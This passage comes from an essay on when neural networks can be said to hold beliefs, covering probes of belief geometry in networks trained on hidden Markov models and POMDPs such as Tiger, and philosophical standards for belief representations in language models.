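Jerpelea also tested whether the student arranges the eight states in a ring, which is separate from how accurate its beliefs are. For each state, Jerpelea averaged the student's activations over all tokens written in that state, then plotted the eight averages on their two main directions of variance. In layers 9 to 11, the averages formed a ring in exactly the chain's order.

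Leftover context could produce this ring by itself. Just after the chain moves from state 2 to state 3, the activations may still contain traces of the words written in state 2. The average for state 3 therefore mixes in a little of states 2 and 4, its only neighbours. Suppose that the student represents the states by eight perpendicular directions $e_i$ of equal length, with no ring at all, and that leftover context makes up a tenth of each average:

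$$\mu_i=0.9\,e_i+0.05\,e_{i-1}+0.05\,e_{i+1}$$

The first two principal components of these averages form a perfect ring in the right order. Any smaller amount of leftover context would also produce the ring. Without leftover context, the averages vary equally in all directions, so even slight mixing between neighbours makes the ring's two directions the strongest.

Jerpelea recognised this trap and recomputed the averages from first dwells only, where there is no previous state to leave traces. The ring disappeared from the two leading components. It could still exist in other directions, so Jerpelea searched for vectors $u$ and $v$ that place the states evenly around a circle:

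$$\mu_i\approx u\cos\frac{2\pi i}{8}+v\sin\frac{2\pi i}{8}$$

with $\mu_i$ measured from the overall mean. In layer 11, the best fit explained 38% of the variance among the eight averages. To find out whether this was unusual, Jerpelea repeated the fit for every possible order of the states around a circle. There are $7!/2=2{,}520$ orders, since rotating or reflecting a circle does not change which states are neighbours. The average fit over all of them is always 2/7, or about 29%, whatever the data, so 38% is only a moderate excess. But the true order ranked first out of 2,520, while in both controls it landed near the middle. Even allowing for a choice among 12 layers, the probability of such a result by luck is about 0.5%.

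The student has therefore learned something about the ring, but it may have learned the transitions and not a ring-shaped arrangement of the states. During the first dwell, the student does not know that the state has not changed yet. At every token, an ideal observer moves 2.5% of its belief in the current state to each neighbour, in case the state has changed. If the student's activations contain such a belief, averaging them mixes neighbouring states just as leftover context does. Suppose that each state has its own perpendicular direction, and that the average belief in the true state is 50 percentage points higher than in distant states. Belief in the two neighbours then has to be only about 5 points higher than in the distant states to produce a fit of 38%. The control with random jumps would not show this effect, because its jumps do not favour neighbours. Averaging only over tokens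 where the observer is nearly certain would help separate the two explanations. Jerpelea also describes the evidence as correlational, since the study includes no interventions, and the study covers only one ring, one set of vectors and one teacher.

The same difficulty affects a dispute about language models that read random walks. In the experiments, 16 unrelated words form a hidden ring or grid, and each word in the text is a neighbour of the one before. The average activations for the words in Llama-3.1-8B gradually take on the shape of the ring or grid. Some researchers infer that the model works out the whole structure, while others argue that it only copies what followed each word earlier. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) argues that both happen. But in a random walk every word after the first follows one of its neighbours, so leftover context can always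 contribute to the shape. The paper's measure of how close neighbouring words lie, where lower means closer, should also have fallen as the ring became visible in the plots. It rose from 0.785 to 0.828, though the change was within the margin of error.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran two interventions, and the second is more convincing. In the first, they replaced the final activation after a walk on the ring with one from a walk on the grid. This made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, including pairs that never appeared together in the ring text. They take this as evidence against pure copying, but the inserted activation came from a run on the grid text, so the model could have copied those pairs from there. In the second, they added a single grid-minus-ring direction, which produced 45% of the full shift in preference, while random and shuffled directions had almost no effect.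 The activations therefore contain a usable signal about which structure generated the text, though this signal could be a summary of local transitions.

### Stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave a language model complete stories and asked it to rate, after each sentence, how happy, sad or frightening the story was from 0 to 10. The ratings followed the plot, dropping when the hero fell into a hole and recovering after a rescue. Linear probes on activations from the story alone predicted the ratings, and adding vectors to the activations shifted the ratings. The distances between emotions in the model's ratings correlated strongly (0.92) with the distances in its activations.

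These experiments cover the gradual, irregular evidence that real text provides and a small HMM leaves out. But a story has no transition table and no true level of sadness at each sentence. The probe's target is the model's own answer, so a perfect score shows only that the activations predict that answer, which may still be wrong. The rating also contains less information than a belief, because Bigelow and colleagues average the possible ratings by their probabilities. A model that puts all its probability on 5 gets the same average as one that splits it evenly between 0 and 10. There is no ideal observer to show which of these states the model should be in, and the same is true for the simplexes that Levinson found in Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders.

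## When does a result in such an environment justify saying that a network has beliefs?

Researchers who know the ideal belief still have to decide what it shows when a network matches it. They often write that a network "represents" the belief, which can mean anything from a good probe score to a claim about what the network thinks. It helps to separate five claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

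| Claim | Evidence needed | Explanation that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The activations contain the information in the belief | A probe recovers the belief on new sequences | The probe reads something correlated with the belief, such as the position in the sequence |
| The activations have the form of the optimal belief | A simple probe does much better after training than before, and separates beliefs that share a forecast | The activations record recent symbols, and the probe does the Bayesian calculation |
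| The network uses the belief | Editing the belief changes the output by the right amount, and random edits of the same size do not | The edit also changes a stored forecast, and only the forecast affects the output |
| The network updates the belief by something like Bayes' rule | After an edit, forecasts respond to later symbols as Bayes' rule requires from the edited belief | The network has memorised the transitions between a few common beliefs |
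| The network believes | The same state guides different choices when the goal changes, and fits with the network's other beliefs | The state links one kind of evidence to one fixed response |

The later claims do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, the coin network that records every flip uses its count of heads and responds correctly when a researcher edits that count, but its memory does not have the form of the optimal belief.

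A test of updating has to run over several steps. Suppose a recurrent network trained on Mess3, with the original experiment's settings, has read AA. A researcher edits its state so that the belief becomes uniform, and the network then reads B. If the network updates the edited belief, it should assign a probability of 0.16 to A as the next symbol. Without the edit, the correct probability would be 0.47.

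A transformer could fail this test and still forecast well by recomputing its answer from the earlier symbols. Piotrowski and colleagues describe one-layer transformers that do this and call it "constrained Bayesian belief updating", although only the result is close to Bayesian and the procedure is not a step-by-step update. A claim that a network is Bayesian should specify whether it refers to the result or the procedure.

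### Which hidden states is the belief about?

Every claim in the table refers to "the" belief, but the belief depends on which hidden-state model the experimenter chooses. For example, we can split the state that emits 0 in the Zero-One-Random process into two copies. The process enters the first copy if the random bit was 0 and the second if it was 1. Both copies emit a 0 and then move to the state that emits 1. The new model has four states and generates exactly the same sequences as the old one.

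A network that keeps only the three-state belief can forecast this process perfectly. A linear probe on that network recovers the three-state belief with an $R^2$ of 1. A linear probe for the four-state belief can do no better than split the probability equally between the two copies, so its $R^2$ on long sequences is only about 0.77. A researcher who had chosen the four-state model would therefore report that the network's belief is incomplete, even though the network has all the information it needs to forecast the process.

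A different redundant state could go unnoticed. If we split the random state into two identical copies, which the process enters with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, the belief in the first copy is always 0.3 times the belief in the original random state. A linear probe therefore recovers all four probabilities perfectly, but this is not evidence that the network distinguishes the copies. A minimal model avoids both problems, so researchers should check that no two hidden states in their model give the same probabilities for future outputs.

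The same ambiguity appears when we start from the machine instead of the data. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, ask which beliefs an observer can consistently attribute to a machine's states. One of their example machines counts two kinds of input, which we can call heads and tails. An observer can read the counts as a belief about the bias of a coin, which could have any value, or as a belief about which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads 75% of the time and one that lands heads 25% of the time. The belief changes as Bayes' rule requires under both readings.

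Virgo and colleagues conclude that a machine's internal dynamics cannot determine which interpretation is correct. A network trained to predict provides more evidence, because it also outputs forecasts. After ten heads and eight tails, the first interpretation implies a probability of 0.55 for another head, starting from a uniform prior, and the second implies 0.70. The training data also fix the prior that an ideal predictor should have. Experiments in known environments therefore leave much less freedom in choosing an interpretation than the general theory does.

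### Can a system's states and actions define its beliefs?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend this approach to systems that act. They consider a machine that has an internal state $m$, produces an output $\omega(m)$ and changes state when it receives an input. An observer may interpret the machine as solving a POMDP by supplying the POMDP and a map $\psi$ from the machine's states to beliefs about the POMDP's hidden states. The interpretation must meet two conditions:

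1. Whenever an input takes the machine from $m$ to $m'$, the belief $\psi(m')$ is the Bayesian update of $\psi(m)$. (If the belief gave that input no chance of occurring, any new belief will do.)
2. The machine's output is the best action for its belief, so that $\omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$, where $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

The machine doesn't have to store probabilities, and it never observes the rewards. The POMDP doesn't have to match the machine's real surroundings either. Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but not necessarily correct.

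A counter for the Tiger problem meets both conditions. It tracks how many more growls have come from one side than the other, from −2 to 2. It listens until one side leads by two, opens the door on the other side and resets. With a hearing accuracy of 0.85 and little discounting, this policy is optimal, and a lead of one corresponds to a belief of 0.85. The same policy is also optimal at an accuracy of 0.90, where a lead of one corresponds to a belief of 0.90. At that accuracy it earns about 1.81 per step over a long run, compared with 1.29 for waiting until the lead is three. The machine's states, transitions and actions are the same in both cases, so they do not determine what it "believes" after one growl.

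If the observer may choose any POMDP, the definition excludes very little. For any deterministic machine with finitely many possible inputs, the observer can choose an environment that sends the machine random inputs and whose hidden state is an exact copy of the machine's state. The observer can then interpret the machine as always certain of this hidden state, and set the reward to 1 for whatever output the machine gives in that state and 0 for every other output. Both conditions then hold, so a light switch meets the definition, as does an untrained recurrent network that reads symbols.

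In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any system that keeps itself or its environment within desired limits as having beliefs about that environment. Here a belief is a set of possible states, without probabilities. They acknowledge that the theorem is permissive enough to cover even a doorstop, whose single belief never changes, and doubt that anyone should take that interpretation seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. In their view, the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the system, although the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real.

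Experimenters remove most of this freedom by fixing the POMDP before they look at the network. A network then meets the first condition if it scores perfectly in one direction of the two-way simulation test, from network to optimal solution. An untrained recurrent network can still do this if every history leaves it in a different state, because $\psi$ can then do the Bayesian calculation itself. The second condition rules out such a network unless it also acts optimally. A trained agent that acts optimally but remembers more than it needs to would meet both conditions, because they allow several machine states to map to one belief.

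In another respect, the definition is too strict, because it requires exact Bayesian updating and optimal action. Biehl and Virgo leave approximate inference for other work. Every trained network makes small errors, so a researcher has to choose how much error to allow. A tolerance based on reward alone can be far too loose. In the harder Tiger tasks, for example, an agent that always listens earns only slightly less reward than one that tracks the tiger.

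### What philosophers ask of a belief

Philosophers disagree about whether beliefs need internal representations. On one view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) instead focus on internal representations, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language model but have limited evidence from its behaviour. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

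| Standard | What it requires | Can a controlled environment test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer | Yes, with the ideal belief as a better target |
| Coherence | The beliefs roughly obey logic and probability, survive rephrasing and extend to combinations such as "A and B" | Partly |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works across subjects | Only if the network learns several processes |
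| Use | The model uses the representation as a belief when it produces its output | Yes, by intervention |

They argue that accuracy alone is not enough to show that a network has beliefs, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, coincide with truth on any usable set of statements. They had already found an example in *Still no lie detector for language models*. Other researchers had trained probes that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were included. Coherence is not enough either, because being believed by most Westerners is about as coherent a property as truth.

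Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. They decided against it because nobody can say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. They allow in a footnote that reasonableness may suit models trained on synthetic data, and being able to apply that standard is the greatest advantage of controlled environments. Suppose the tiger is on the right but the first two growls come from the left. The ideal belief that it is on the left is then 0.970. An accuracy test would count that belief as an error, while a comparison with the ideal belief would correctly count it as a success.

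Coherence is easy to overestimate in these environments. If a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression with an offset to beliefs that add up to one, the resulting probe's readings will add up to one whatever the network does, because the training targets do. A better test is whether different histories with the same belief, such as 00 and 100 in Zero-One-Random, give the same reading. If a network tracks several processes at once, researchers can also test beliefs about combinations, provided that the probability of "A in the first process and B in the second" differs from the product of the separate probabilities.

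Controlled environments can also test whether beliefs change in an orderly way as evidence arrives, which the four standards leave out. People usually expect this of beliefs, and the standard Bayesian rule specifies the exact change. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether language models should have to meet such a requirement, partly because the methods for measuring changes in belief were immature. In an HMM, the correct effect of each new symbol on the belief is known.

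Mendozza and Søgaard (*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, 2026) applied the four standards to language models. They found strong accuracy in large models but only moderate coherence. Truth directions were uniform when the training data was diverse, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed behaviour. They conclude that the models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories. Other researchers drop a standard when they cannot apply it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) could not test accuracy under its experimental conditions and relied on coherence and consistency, although coherence is the standard that properties other than truth satisfy most easily.

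Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They argue that probes cannot distinguish believing a claim from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on, perhaps without believing it. What people accept depends on what is at stake. Probes could also miss beliefs that vary between contexts. They add that results can depend on the researcher's own concepts. Probes of networks that play the board game Othello gave very different results depending on how the researchers classified the features of the game.

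They therefore want researchers to study behaviour across many contexts before labelling internal states. A controlled environment makes some of this possible. In Tiger, for example, a researcher could train one agent on two versions, in which meeting the tiger loses either 100 or 10 points, and tell it at the start which version applies. After one growl, opening the door on the other side earns −6.5 points on average in the first version and +7 in the second, so the action should change. In both versions, the ideal belief that the tiger is on the side of the growl is 0.85. If a probe fitted on one version also reads 0.85 in the other, the agent's estimate doesn't depend on the stakes, as expected of a belief. If the reading changed with the stakes, the state would look more like acceptance.

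### When a probe finds nothing

Known solutions can help distinguish between the possible explanations for a failed probe. Researchers should first check whether the task requires the distinctions in the belief. If some of them don't affect prediction or reward, a network can perform well without representing them. In other tasks the distinctions matter, but too rarely for the network to learn them. For example, an observer of Zero-One-Random makes only about 2.3 of the first 1,000 forecasts from an uncertain belief. A network trained on long sequences could handle those beliefs badly and still have an almost optimal average loss.

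Researchers should next check the network's performance, because an undertrained or undersized network may lack the belief. They should measure any shortfall from the optimum separately for the histories that test the belief, since an average over all positions can hide a shortfall on those histories.

If a network forecasts well but a probe doesn't find the belief, the belief may be in a form or place that the probe cannot read. On Random-Random-XOR, for example, Shai and colleagues had to combine activations from all the layers to recover it. Piotrowski and colleagues found a fractal between attention and the feedforward layer, and a researcher who looked only there might conclude that the network had learned the wrong belief. A more flexible probe can reveal a nonlinear code, but the same test then has to be run on an untrained network for comparison.

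How much a negative result shows also depends on the architecture. If a recurrent network's forecasts are optimal, a probe that finds no belief in its state has missed one that is there, but a transformer with optimal forecasts may really have no complete belief at the position the researcher examined. Similarly, Herrmann and Levinstein point out that better methods might reveal a uniform code for truth in a language model even if present methods find none.

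### From small networks to large ones

The best argument for extending the results to larger networks is that the reason for tracking a belief does not depend on size. Next-symbol prediction rewards any summary of the past that improves forecasts, and language models learn from the same loss as the small networks. Similar belief geometry appears in transformers and several recurrent architectures, so it is not specific to one design. Pretrained language models can also predict sequences from an HMM that first appears in the prompt. Larger networks should also have more capacity to represent accurate beliefs.

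However, the small networks had far more capacity than their tasks required, and they came close to the optimum. No language model has that much spare capacity or comes that close to the optimum on ordinary text. It has to track some hidden variables only roughly and ignore others, and the theory of optimal prediction does not predict which compromises training will favour.

Compromises can change the belief itself, for example if a network saves space by storing a separate probability for each hidden fact. Suppose two facts are each equally likely to be true or false, and the evidence then shows that exactly one of them is true. The separate probabilities both stay at 1/2. A network that stored only those would assign a 1/4 probability that both facts are true, when the correct probability is zero. Small transformers started with separate probabilities like these even when this reduced accuracy,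 and only some of them later corrected it.

The intermediate experiments give the argument mixed support. When pretrained models read HMM symbols, a short memory explained much of their behaviour. In the planted-variable study, a control that had never seen the ring did almost as well as the student that had. So the small networks provide good hypotheses about large ones and tests that researchers can repeat at larger scales, but they do not show that a language model has an approximately optimal belief about everything that would help it predict.

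### From hidden states to propositions

A proposition such as "the tiger is behind the left door" corresponds to a set of the environment's hidden states, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. This probability is a degree of belief in the decision-theoretic sense. An agent that acts on it, and would act differently if its goals changed, does much of what people expect of a believer.

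Text also has hidden causes, many of which are facts about the world. Some critics object that a language model cannot believe anything because it only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein answer that this confuses a system's goal with the means it uses to achieve it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce.

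Behavioural evidence supports the step too. Smolin and Wilder gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains, such as patients who might have kidney disease, and asked for 16 different judgements or decisions about each case. The test inferred a single degree of belief $z$ from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the model of behaviour was

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})}=\alpha+\beta\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

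where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the question. This restriction matters because a single number could encode any behaviour if the formula were flexible enough. For highly capable models, $z$ explained about 60–90% of the variance in the remaining answers, and adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models were much less predictable. The test shows that an estimate of one fact can guide many kinds of decision, as a belief should. It doesn't show whether the estimate is the one that the evidence supports.

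The best argument against the step is that text prediction rewards knowing what people will write, even when it is false. If 90% of writers repeat a false claim, a good predictor should expect the claim to appear, whether or not it also represents the claim as false. The experimenter also supplies the labels in small environments. A network trained on Tiger has no contact with tigers or doors outside the game, and it doesn't use its "belief" in any other reasoning. A posterior over three hidden states supports very little of what people can do with a belief about Paris, such as combining it with one about Proust, negating it, or using it to answer a new question.

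An artificial environment could separate what is true from what a speaker is likely to say. Suppose a hidden ball is equally likely to be red or not red. One speaker reports correctly whether it is red 90% of the time, and another gets it wrong 80% of the time. The first speaker says that the ball is red, so the ideal belief that it is red is 0.90. The chance that the next statement is also "red" is 0.82 if the first speaker talks again and 0.26 if the second speaker talks instead. A network that represents the ball's colour should keep the same estimate of it in both cases while its forecast of the next statement changes.
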